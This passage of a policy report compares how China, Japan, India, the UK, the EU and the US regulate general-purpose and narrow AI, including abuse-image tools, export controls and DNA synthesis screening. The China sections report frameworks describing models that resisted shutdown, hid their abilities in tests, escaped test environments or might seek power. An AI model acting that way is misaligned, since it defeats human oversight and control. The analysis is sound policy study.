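A national standard in force since November 2025 sets out basic safety requirements for these services. In CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a translation of the standard, the editors doubt that regulators can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly. An earlier version, from February 2024, gives an idea of the tests. The company drew at least 300 questions from a bank of questions that the model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95 percent of them. It could therefore answer

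300 × 0.05 = 15 questions

and still pass. That would be far too lax for questions about growing a pathogen, but the bank was mainly about political content and discrimination.

Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content with both a mark that people can see or hear and hidden data in the file.

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) concludes that the main motive for China's binding AI rules has been to control politically sensitive content. This explains why officials ask whether a service can influence the public, a test unrelated to a model's ability to work with proteins.

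### Why a laboratory's biological tool falls outside

The 2023 measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A university group that designs enzymes with its own software therefore doesn't have to file anything under the measures, regardless of what else the software could design.

If the group put the tool on a public website, the measures might apply, because they cover text, images, audio, video "and other content", which could include protein sequences. The group would probably not need a security assessment, since a protein sequence doesn't sway public opinion. It would still have the general duties, but none of them requires checking whether the tool can design toxins.

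It is less clear whether the measures apply if the group publishes the weights. They count an organisation as a provider if it offers its service through a programming interface or by other means, but a file that people download and run themselves is not obviously a service.

Two other Chinese laws come closer to covering the risk. The Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, sorts biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk, and requires approval or registration for the first two. It defines biotechnology broadly enough that designing an organism on a computer might count as research. However, the law does not mention AI, and its controls are better suited to laboratories that handle microbes than to programmers who train models. A scientist who used an AI design in a high-risk experiment would need approval for the experiment, but the person who released the design tool probably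 would not need approval to release it.

China's ethics-review rules for science, in force since December 2023, are more promising. Institutions that do sensitive research in life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee, which reviews projects before they start. Some projects also need a second review by outside experts, including those that create new species that could greatly affect people or ecosystems, and those that develop AI systems that can mobilise public opinion. Biological models as such are not on the list for second review. A committee could still question a plan to train a model on dangerous viruses, but the rules don't specify which tests it should demand or when a result is too dangerous to publish.

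### The AI Safety Governance Framework

China's most detailed official account of dangerous capabilities is in version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is voluntary. TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, published it with the national computer emergency centre in September 2025. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the framework series as a "toolbox" and notes that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had become cautious about issuing new binding rules.

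Version 2.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework introduced five grades of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the grade depends on the application scenario, the level of intelligence and the scale of use. TC260 asked regulators in each sector to adapt this scheme, and ten days later invited organisations to help turn it into a formal standard.

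The scheme doesn't separate general-purpose models from narrow ones. The level of intelligence may give the broadest models higher risk grades, but it is only one of three factors, and TC260 set no minimum size. A narrow program that controls a chemical plant could get a high grade. A protein-design tool is harder to grade because few people use it. If scale counts for much, a tool used by ten scientists will seem safe, even though one malicious user could cause a disaster.

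Version 2.0 notes that models learn from broad data that may include the basics of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Extremists could use such models to acquire that knowledge and even to "design, manufacture, synthesize and use" the weapons (translated in Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). One remedy it proposes is to leave sensitive data out of training. This makes sense for a chatbot but is harder for a model of viruses, because a vaccine researcher may need the same sequences.

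Sheehan and Singer point out that version 2.0 was also the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of open weights, which Chinese companies publish in large numbers. The drafters warned that open weights could make it easier for criminals to train malicious models, but offered little beyond a call for better assessment.

They also took loss of control seriously, writing that AI might one day copy itself, seek power and compete with humanity for control. They wanted people to keep the final decision at critical stages and suggested "circuit breakers" for extreme situations.

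TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on 14 September, keeps the three grading factors but puts more emphasis on AI agents. It describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities during tests, or broke out of a test environment and entered real computer systems. It gives cyberattacks their own category, distinguishes attackers who use AI from agents that start an attack by themselves while pursuing a legitimate task, and warns that defences based on fixed rules may fail against both. It also counts foreign export controls on chips and software as a safety risk, which suggests that Chinese officials use the term broadly.

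Version 3.0 is not mandatory either. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called it a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the US would. The first framework gives them some evidence. TC260 mapped out the standards it needed within four months, and the labelling standards were in force a year after it came out, although labelling is a much easier subject than weapons.

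### The announcements of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law and write safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. China still has no national statute devoted to AI, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) reported that the law would cover key AI applications and resources such as data and computing power, but found no timetable.

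Standards for the whole life cycle could matter more than the law for models like the ones that attacked Hugging Face in July, because the standards would apply during development, before there is a service to register. That depends on whether they are binding and which developers they cover.

Two weeks later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on frontier risk. It warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI rapidly improving itself in an "intelligence explosion" could develop goals contrary to people's expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay did not call for slowing AI development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather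 than a change of policy.

None of these announcements sets a tier for frontier models. The closest proposal is an unofficial draft law that a group of Chinese legal scholars published in March 2024. Its "critical AI" class would include foundation models above an unspecified level of compute, parameters or use. If legislators adopted this idea, China's rules would be closer to those of the EU and South Korea, but the class would still exclude dangerous narrow tools unless they were used in critical settings.

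### Systems A, B and C under Chinese rules

The same system can have very different duties depending on who can use it. The table assumes that the developers are in mainland China.

| System | Used only by its developer | Offered to the public as an online service |
|---|---|---|
| A: very large general-purpose model | No filing or security assessment | Security assessment, algorithm filing and labels |
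| B: open biological sequence model | No filing; perhaps an ethics review | General duties at most; filing unlikely |
| C: university protein-design tool | No filing; perhaps an ethics review | General duties at most; filing unlikely |

The CAC would examine only A, mostly for the text it might generate. A version of A a thousand times smaller would go through the same procedure. An ethics committee might review B and C at the start of the project, which none of the US state laws would require, but a committee that considered only patients and laboratory animals could approve both without discussing weapons.

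### Japan's promotion act

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The act mainly encourages AI research and use. It set up a headquarters led by the prime minister and requires the government to write a basic plan and guidelines. Companies that develop or use AI are expected to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights, then advise the companies involved. The act contains no fines and doesn't require developers to test their models.

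Japan's government was worried that Japanese companies and the public used AI less than their counterparts abroad, and that heavy rules would widen the gap. It expected the criminal code, privacy law and rules for particular industries to deal with most harms, with guidelines to fill the gaps. Because the act has no binding duties, a separate tier for powerful models would have made little sense. The cabinet adopted the first basic plan in December 2025, and it has guided policy since. The plan calls for a stronger AI Safety Institute, which could help Japan learn more about dangerous models but would not give it the power to stop them.

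### India's guidelines and its labelling rules

India's IT ministry published AI governance guidelines in November 2025, with "innovation over restraint" as one of seven principles. The ministry asks developers to obey existing law, publish information about risks, handle complaints and adopt voluntary safeguards. It also proposes a national database of AI incidents and a way of assessing risk based on evidence of harm in India, because foreign risk categories might not fit Indian conditions.

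The drafters saw no need for a separate AI law yet. They thought existing laws on information technology, data protection and consumer rights already covered many of the risks, and that the government could amend them if gaps appeared. This approach is reasonable for deepfakes or unfair lending, but less convincing for biological design tools, because the first evidence of harm could be an outbreak.

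India added binding rules in February 2026, around the time of the New Delhi summit, but they cover content, regardless of which model produced it. Platforms must make sure that realistic AI-generated images, audio and video carry labels, and must remove unlawful material within three hours of an official order.

### The case for rules by use, and its limits

India's labelling rules show the main advantage of regulating by service and use. A small model can make a convincing fake, so a compute threshold would miss much of the problem, while a rule about fakes applies whatever the size of the model. The same is true of rules for hiring software or children's chatbots. Developers can't escape such rules by distilling a large model into a small one, as they can under the US state laws.

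Supporters also argue that rules about uses stay current for longer, because a threshold of 10^26 operations may be wrong within a few years, but people will still object to fraud. China's experience only partly supports this. Officials did not have to revise a compute threshold, but they wrote new rules in 2022, 2023 and 2025 as new products appeared, and they are now working on rules again because of AI agents.

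China's service rules start to apply when a company offers a service to the public, and India's when someone posts content. This can be too late, because by then a developer may have lost control of a model during a test, a thief may have copied its weights, or a laboratory may have put them online. TC260's framework describes models breaking out of test environments, but the 2023 measures do not require a Chinese company to prevent this in a model it has not released.

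This matters more when the harm can't be undone. A regulator can order a bank to fix a lending program and compensate the customers it refused, but nobody can recall a pathogen or a design tool that thousands of people have downloaded. A rule based on purpose can still apply early if it covers building or possessing a tool as well as using it. However, legislators then have to name the purpose in advance, which doesn't help with a tool like C.

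## Bans and export controls on single-purpose tools

Governments regulate some narrow AI directly when its purpose is clear. The UK and the EU have passed bans on tools for making child sexual abuse images and fake nude pictures, and the US has restricted exports of software that finds objects in satellite images. None of these rules depends on how much compute a developer used or how many tasks a model can do.

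### The UK offence covering abuse-image tools

Offenders can make abuse-image tools by training ordinary image models further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, according to the UK government's factsheet on the new offence. Some sell the resulting models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that tracks abuse images online, found a web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. It identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from about 13 the year before.

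British law already prohibited child sexual abuse images, but not the AI models used to make them. In April, Parliament passed the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating these images, or in helping someone create them. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence covers model weights, a small add-on file that changes what a model produces, and a website that runs the model for paying users. The definition doesn't mention AI or set a minimum size.

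The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The offence also applies to British citizens and companies acting abroad, and company directors are liable if they consented to it or knowingly ignored it. The Scottish version covers tools for making photographs and images that look like photographs, while the version for the rest of the UK also covers tools for making other prohibited images, such as drawings.

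Someone accused of possessing or supplying a tool has a defence if they can prove that they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what it was. This defence doesn't apply to making a tool. The intelligence agencies, Ofcom (the online safety regulator) and people investigating crime have separate defences. A company that unknowingly hosts a user's tool isn't liable if it removes the tool promptly once it finds out.

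The test is whether someone made or adapted the tool "for use" in creating abuse images. An ordinary image generator doesn't meet it merely because a determined user could get past the filters, and the government promises in its factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". System E, the image model built to produce abuse images, clearly meets it. Training data or advertising would often be enough to prove a tool's purpose. A harder case would be a model that someone adapted for legal pornography and sold without safeguards, knowing that some customers wanted abuse images. The act doesn't specify whether an unlawful use must be the tool's only or main purpose, so a court might have to decide.

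### Authorised testing and the missing start date

A developer that tests its safeguards by asking its own model for a child sexual abuse image creates an illegal image if the safeguards fail. In November 2025 the UK government announced a plan to let "authorised testers", including technology companies and child safety charities, examine models before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

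The act lets the Secretary of State create a defence for these testers and set conditions and fees. The defence would cover testing whether a model can produce prohibited images and investigating tools that may have been built to do so. This power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but testers are protected only after ministers make regulations and then authorise them to test. Parliament must approve the regulations under the procedure described in the *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025).

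The offence was not yet in force by early December 2026. Under the act, the Secretary of State chooses the start date for England and Wales, while Scottish ministers and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice choose their own. A Ministry of Justice circular, which Powell summarised in *MOJ circular* on 9 November, announced that several other offences from the act had taken effect, but not this one. Prosecutors can already charge E's owner over abuse images, but they can't yet charge someone under the new offence just for having the tool.

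### Apps that create fake nude images

A related UK offence, covering tools for making fake intimate images of adults, has been in force since 29 June. These tools, often called nudification apps, typically turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude. The offence differs from the abuse-image offence in several ways.

| | Child sexual abuse images | Fake intimate images of adults |
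|---|---|---|
| Test for the tool | Someone made or adapted it for that use | A reasonable person would think someone made or supplied it for that use |
| Making and supplying | Offence | Offence |
| Possessing | Offence | Not an offence |
| Defence of taking all reasonable steps to prevent misuse | No | Yes |
| Maximum sentence | 5 years | 3 years |
| In force in early December 2026 | No | Yes |

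The reasonable-person test makes it harder for a seller to escape the law by calling a nudification app a photo editor. A court can consider all the circumstances, which could include the app's advertisements and how customers mostly use it. The defence protects developers who took all reasonable steps to stop people from making such images without the subject's consent. An equivalent defence would make little sense for a tool built to make child abuse images, because such a tool has no lawful use. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) introduced guidance for police on 15 October, more than three months after the offence took effect.

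The EU put its ban in the AI Act. Article 5 already prohibited several practices, including:

- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm
- scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them unfairly
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their personality or a profile
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet
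- inferring people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons.

These bans apply to narrow systems as well as general ones, unlike the EU's tiers for general-purpose models. The maximum fine is higher, at €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. Several of the bans depend on the setting. A company may not use emotion-recognition software to judge whether its staff are bored, but may use similar software to detect when a pilot is tired.

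The original list did not include nudification apps. Negotiators for the European Parliament and EU governments agreed on 7 May 2026 to ban them, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*. The agreement followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which people had used to undress others in photographs. The ban was part of a package that mostly simplified the AI Act and postponed some of its duties. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's negotiators, called it "an outright ban on AI nudification apps" in the European Parliament's *AI Act*. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* records that the new provisions became applicable on 2 December 2026.

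The EU ban on "nudification" apps covers child sexual abuse material and intimate images of people who haven't consented. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), it prohibits selling an AI system for the purpose of creating such content, or selling one that lacks reasonable measures to prevent it. The ban also applies to those who use the systems.

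The EU ban also prohibits selling systems without reasonable safeguards. A company with a general-purpose image generator therefore has to take precautions against one foreseeable misuse, undressing people, even if it didn't intend that use. A law limited to a system's purpose would probably not have covered Grok, because its developers didn't build it to undress people.

### Export controls on software and model weights

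Export controls restrict who can receive a tool abroad, but usually don't restrict its use within the country. In January 2020, the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export certain software for analysing satellite images and similar data to any country except Canada. Armies can use this software to find vehicles or missile launchers, but it can also help map crops and flood damage.

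The rule covered only software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model often used on images, to automate the analysis. The software also had to do all of the following:

1. let the user mark examples of an object, such as a truck, through a graphical interface
2. adjust the examples to reduce differences in size, colour and rotation
3. train the network on them
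4. use the trained network to find the same kind of object in other images.

A program without the graphical interface fell outside the rule, even if it identified trucks equally well. Such a narrow definition spares most companies from applying for licences, but it becomes outdated quickly. Many newer image models don't use convolutional networks, and general-purpose models can now identify objects in photographs without training on those particular objects.

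The department used a temporary category meant for newly controlled technologies. It extended the original one-year control twice, to January 2023. Keeping the software in that category longer required a formal finding that doing so served national security or foreign policy. Exporters would therefore need to check the current control list rather than rely on the 2020 rule.

Five years after the satellite-imagery rule, the department tried to control general-purpose models by their training compute. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, issued in January 2025, would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies based in the US and certain allied countries. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the department announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. The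 government still has other export powers over AI, including those it used against Anthropic in June 2026.

The 2025 rule would have covered System A, the very large general-purpose model, if its developer kept the weights closed. It would not have covered System B, the nonprofit's biological sequence model, both because B used about 2 percent of the threshold compute and because the rule exempted open weights. US export controls generally don't apply to software that anyone can download, since a foreign buyer can get it without a licensed shipment. The same exemption would apply to System C, the university's protein-design tool, if the laboratory published it. The Treasury's investment rule can apply to a company that develops an open model, because it restricts funding rather than access to the model.

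### Autonomous weapons

Civil AI laws largely leave out military systems, including narrow ones meant to kill. The EU and South Korean laws both exempt them. Governments discuss autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike, in separate talks. These have run in Geneva since 2014 without producing a treaty. They work by consensus, so a single country can block a binding text, and the US and Russia have both resisted one. A purpose test can easily identify a weapon, but the governments that would have to accept a ban on autonomous weapons also want to use them.

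### Why a purpose test works for E but not for B or C

Parliament could ban tools designed to produce illegal images without depriving anyone of a legitimate product. The few people with a good reason to handle these tools, such as police officers and safety testers, are easy to list as exceptions. The law already defined the illegal images, so legislators could define the tools by what they were meant to produce.

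C lacks these features. Suppose Parliament copied the abuse-image offence and made it a crime to make, adapt or possess a tool for designing biological weapons. C's makers would have committed no offence, because they wanted new enzymes and medicines. If a terrorist downloaded C and used it to design a toxin, C would still be a tool that the university made for medicine. The terrorist might be guilty of another crime, such as developing a toxin without a peaceful reason, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment under the UK's Biological Weapons Act 1974. But that Act would not have required the university to test C or restrict who could download it.

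The ban would still have some value because it could apply to someone who retrained C on toxin data to make deadlier poisons, particularly if they had discussed their plans online or advertised the result. Police could then intervene before anyone made a toxin. Similarly, B's makers trained it to help biologists, but someone could adapt its open weights for a weapons project, and only the adapted version would clearly fall under the ban.

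Adapting a useful tool for harm can take a very small change. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with software that a company used to design medicines. The software normally penalised molecules that it predicted would be toxic. The researchers made it reward toxicity instead, and in less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their criteria, including the nerve agent VX. They didn't make any of the molecules, so the predictions for new ones were untested. Inspecting such a tool may reveal little about its purpose, because the toxicity predictions a drug developer needs to avoid harmful molecules can also help a poisoner find them.

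Lawmakers could instead ban any tool that people *could* use to design a weapon. That would cover C, but also much of the software in an ordinary biology laboratory. A licensing system could let approved scientists keep using that software, but the regulator would then have to decide, without relying on a tool's purpose, which tools were too dangerous to release and who could have them.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 already covers dual-use hacking tools. It is an offence to make, adapt or supply a program intending that someone use it to commit a computer crime, or to supply one believing that it is likely to be used that way. The developer of System D, the mid-sized model trained to find software flaws, would probably be safe if it sold D to hospitals to help them repair their systems, but it would be liable to prosecution if it sold D on a forum for extortionists. The law sensibly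 distinguishes the two sales, but it doesn't prevent the harm if a hospital employee passes D on to a criminal, or if the developer publishes D's weights in good faith.

The EU's requirement of reasonable safeguards suggests a better approach to such tools, because even well-intentioned developers have to take precautions. The requirement is easier to apply to images than to biology. Investigators can give an app a photograph of a consenting adult and see whether it produces a nude, but they may need laboratory work to tell whether a protein is toxic. Developers of biological tools also have no settled standard for which precautions are reasonable. Evo 2's makers left dangerous viruses out of its training data, but its weights are open, so anyone who downloads them can train the model on those viruses later.

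## Controls on DNA orders and laboratory research

Biological design tools are hard to judge by their size or purpose, so policy has largely moved to the step where a design becomes physical material. Two US policies from 2026 take this approach. A November policy will require federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that check their orders. A July policy withholds federal money from research that makes organisms or toxins more dangerous. Neither policy stops people from building and publishing biological models, except in federally funded work with certain foreign partners.

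### Why governments check DNA orders

System C, the university's protein-design tool, only produces a description of a protein. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out that someone has to make and test an AI-generated design before anyone knows whether it is useful or dangerous. Scientists usually start by ordering DNA that encodes the design, often online from a specialised company.

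Companies that sell synthetic DNA are easier to regulate than AI design tools. A supplier knows what a customer has ordered and where to send it, and can refuse the order, whereas a laboratory that has published a tool with open weights doesn't know who is using it and can't stop them. Checking orders also leaves scientists free to use these tools to design medicines and enzymes. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) calls synthetic DNA and RNA "an outstanding biotech governance chokepoint".

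A check at this point is also useful because safeguards on the models sometimes fail. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that some working scientists had got around the biological safeguards on its models. The company did not claim that they meant any harm.

Dangerous organisms can also be made without ordering DNA. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*, quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who warns that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without having it made from scratch. She thinks screening is necessary but also favors spending more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a natural pandemic too.

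### Checking the sequence and the customer

Synthesis screening combines two checks. In the sequence check, software compares the order with "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic material linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. In the customer check, the supplier verifies the buyer's identity and checks whether they have a legitimate reason for the order. Suppliers need both checks because a vaccine laboratory may have good reason to order part of a dangerous virus. If the software flags an order, someone usually has to review it before the supplier decides whether to fill it.

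The DNA synthesis industry began screening orders voluntarily. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), private organisations took the first steps after scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002, and screening software for DNA companies followed in the mid-2000s. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, later wrote a common procedure for checking sequences and customers.

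Monrad and her colleagues' targets for 2030 give an idea of how far there is to go. They want more than 80 percent of companies that sell synthetic DNA or the machines that make it to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90 percent applies to the companies that screen, the share of all companies that would catch a dangerous order is

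0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent

A criminal would look for a careless supplier, so even a few such companies could undermine the system. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies to leave enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily tell which suppliers are careless. Finally, they want synthetic DNA to stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy.

### From the 2023 order to the 2026 policy

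In Executive Order 14110, which also set compute thresholds for AI models, President Biden directed the White House to encourage DNA suppliers to screen orders. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy responded with its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). Recipients of federal life sciences funding were to buy synthetic DNA and the machines that make it only from suppliers that followed the framework's screening rules, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. Suppliers largely certified their own compliance. They could also choose their own screening software, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

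President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the framework remained in place. On 5 May 2025 he signed Executive Order 14292, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research", which required agencies to revise or replace the framework. In its response to the order, EBRC (2025), a consortium of engineering biology researchers, quotes a passage calling for "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening, the same three adjectives the Biden White House had used. The two administrations disagreed about whether AI developers should have to report on their models, but they wanted much the same screening from DNA companies. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the momentum behind screening to national security concerns in both parties, industry support and biosecurity incidents.

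The White House issued the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, on 5 November 2026, 15 months behind schedule. It will take effect in stages and apply in full from October 2027.

### What the November policy requires

Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another recipient, will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from "Adherent Suppliers". The same goes for benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. The health department will keep a public list of these suppliers, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions. To get on the list, a supplier must:

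- submit every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of DNA or RNA, to a screening service that the government has verified
- verify the identity and legitimacy of its customers
- report flagged orders to the federal authorities
- keep its screening records for at least eight years.

A stretch of 50 nucleotides can encode only about 16 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. The 2024 framework started with stretches of 200 nucleotides, which can encode about 66.

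NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, will write the screening standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and verify the screening services. It will also test services and suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. This is much better than letting suppliers assess themselves, because a supplier may not know what its software misses.

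The policy is also stricter about benchtop synthesisers. A new machine must not run a job unless a verified screening service has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use. Without this rule, a laboratory could buy a machine from a careful supplier and then make any sequence it wanted.

A recipient that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to supervise what their laboratories buy. Violators can also face action under the False Claims Act, which penalizes fraud against the government.

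The Congressional Research Service notes that the policy makes suppliers and their customers responsible, but "not necessarily" the developers of biological design tools or the AI models that support them. A federally funded university that developed such a tool would have to follow the purchasing rules when it buys DNA, but it could still publish the tool without testing it.

### The July policy on dangerous research

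The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which Executive Order 14292 also called for, prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. This is research that could both make a biological agent more harmful, for example by helping it spread or resist treatment, and have serious consequences for society. Biological agents include microbes and toxins from living things.

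A project that might have such a result can get federal money only after an independent review body examines it and recommends that it go ahead. Scientists must declare in writing whether their proposals could meet the definition. Each year the review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project does not meet the definition.

The policy covers plans to make a dangerous agent, even one designed on a computer. A federally funded team could use C to design a more potent toxin, but it could not use federal money to make the toxin if doing so met the definition. The policy also replaces a list-based approach with a risk-based one, which suits computer-designed agents because officials can't list an organism that nobody has made yet.

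"Purely computational" research is not prohibited unless it involves an "entity of concern". Scientists can build models and software, and even use them to "design novel forms of biological agents". This is because gain-of-function research is defined as work *with* a biological agent, and a model or a file of DNA letters is not a biological agent.

Entities of concern are certain foreign countries, institutions and individuals. Federal agencies may not fund life sciences research in those countries, or research that those institutions or people conduct outside the US. The policy counts bioinformatics as life sciences research, so the prohibition can apply to work done entirely on computers. It depends on who does the work and where, not on what any resulting model can do. Officials could not fund even a harmless model of wheat genes if it were built in a country of concern, though they could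 fund an American team to train a model on viruses that infect people.

There is a good case for exempting computational work from the policy, since a file cannot infect anyone and vaccine designers use many of the same tools. But a federally funded team can publish a model that people not covered by the policy then use. The drafters seem to have recognised that information can be dangerous. Their definition of serious consequences for society includes an "information hazard", though this counts only if the research involves a biological agent.

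For now, the White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy refers to the risks of AI but does not call for banning its use in hazardous biological projects. The policy also gives the monitoring group no power to restrict a model.

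The funding ban doesn't make privately funded gain-of-function research illegal, and the drafters acknowledge that Congress would have to pass a law to stop all of it. Institutions that receive federal life sciences money must report such work to their main funding agency. The government "strongly" encourages other institutions to adopt similar oversight but doesn't require it. Research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review committees, so much of the system was not yet running in early December.

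### The UK and the EU

The UK government published screening guidance for DNA suppliers and their customers in October 2024. It recommends similar checks on sequences and buyers, but it is voluntary. Only legislation could make screening compulsory for every supplier in the country.

The Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, would legally require companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop DNA synthesizers in the EU to screen orders and customers. Unlike the US policy, it would cover sales to privately funded buyers. It will not take effect unless the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it. If they do, the EU will regulate a company that makes the DNA for a dangerous protein more strictly than the developer of the narrow AI tool that designed the protein.

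### Gaps in screening

The largest gap in the US policy is that companies and individuals without federal funding can buy from suppliers that do no screening. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private buyers may find it simpler to screen everyone, and Kevin Esvelt of MIT told *Science* that he hopes the policy will push companies to do so. But as the Nuclear Threat Initiative points out, nothing requires them to, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Companies that screen then have to compete with companies that have lower costs because they don't.

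Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) found in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that many suppliers, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, have no explicit duty to screen orders. Hopkins suggests that American rules could spread through trade, because foreign companies would have to screen to keep American customers. This is plausible for large exporters but much less likely for small companies that sell only in their own region. Under the current policy, even exporters can ignore the rules if their American customers are privately funded.

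The rules for benchtop machines apply only to new machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace the older machines that many laboratories already own, but doesn't require it. Esvelt also objects that the policy exempts sequences shorter than 50 nucleotides.

AI can design harmful sequences that existing screening software may miss. A team led by Microsoft researchers confidentially warned the software's makers, who had developed updates that catch most such designs by the time the team published its findings in October 2025. Google DeepMind has developed another safeguard, SynthID Bio, which is still a proof of concept. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, it watermarks AI-generated proteins without impairing their function. A watermark could help DNA suppliers recognise where a design came from, but only if the developers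 of design tools adopt it.

Much depends on whether NIST can carry out its new duties, which are "subject to the availability of funding". It already has a research programme, *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening as real progress, but said that NIST had a lot to do in a short time and might not get the money. If the tests are late or superficial, the public list of suppliers could give buyers false confidence.

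### The campaign for a law

On 3 June 2026, five months before the new policy, scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials published a letter asking Congress to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA and for the equipment needed to make them. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that they also wanted suppliers to keep records, which can help investigators trace an attack.

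The letter's signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, Nobel laureates and leaders of American DNA companies, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, which helped organise the letter. Some signatories have a commercial interest in a screening law. It would cost AI companies little, since the duties would fall on others, and it would stop careless DNA companies from undercutting careful ones. These interests don't weaken the argument for the law. Companies rarely ask the government to regulate their own products, and the DNA companies would bear much of the cost.

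Members of Congress have introduced several bills. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes one from Senator Tom Cotton that would subject DNA suppliers selling to American customers to audits and adversarial tests. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. The combined law would apply to every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop machines, whether or not the buyer has federal funding. The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules, and NIST would test screening services against AI-designed sequences.

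A law would also be harder to undo than the November policy, which a future president could rewrite. Like the FRONTIER Act, the current bills will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes them.

### Systems B and C under the US policies

System B is the nonprofit's open-weight biological sequence model. The table shows what the two policies, once fully in force, would require at each step from building B or C to using a design in the laboratory. The table covers only cases where no entity of concern is involved.

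| Step | With federal life sciences funding | Without federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| Train or publish B or C | Not prohibited | Not prohibited |
| Use it to design a protein or an organism | Not prohibited | Not prohibited |
| Order the DNA | Must use a listed supplier | May use any supplier |
| Make an agent more dangerous | No federal money for the work | Not prohibited by these policies |

The Federal Select Agent Program controls listed pathogens and toxins regardless of who funds the research, and making a biological weapon is a crime. But the programme covers only some dangerous agents, and the Congressional Research Service found no other single federal law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties.

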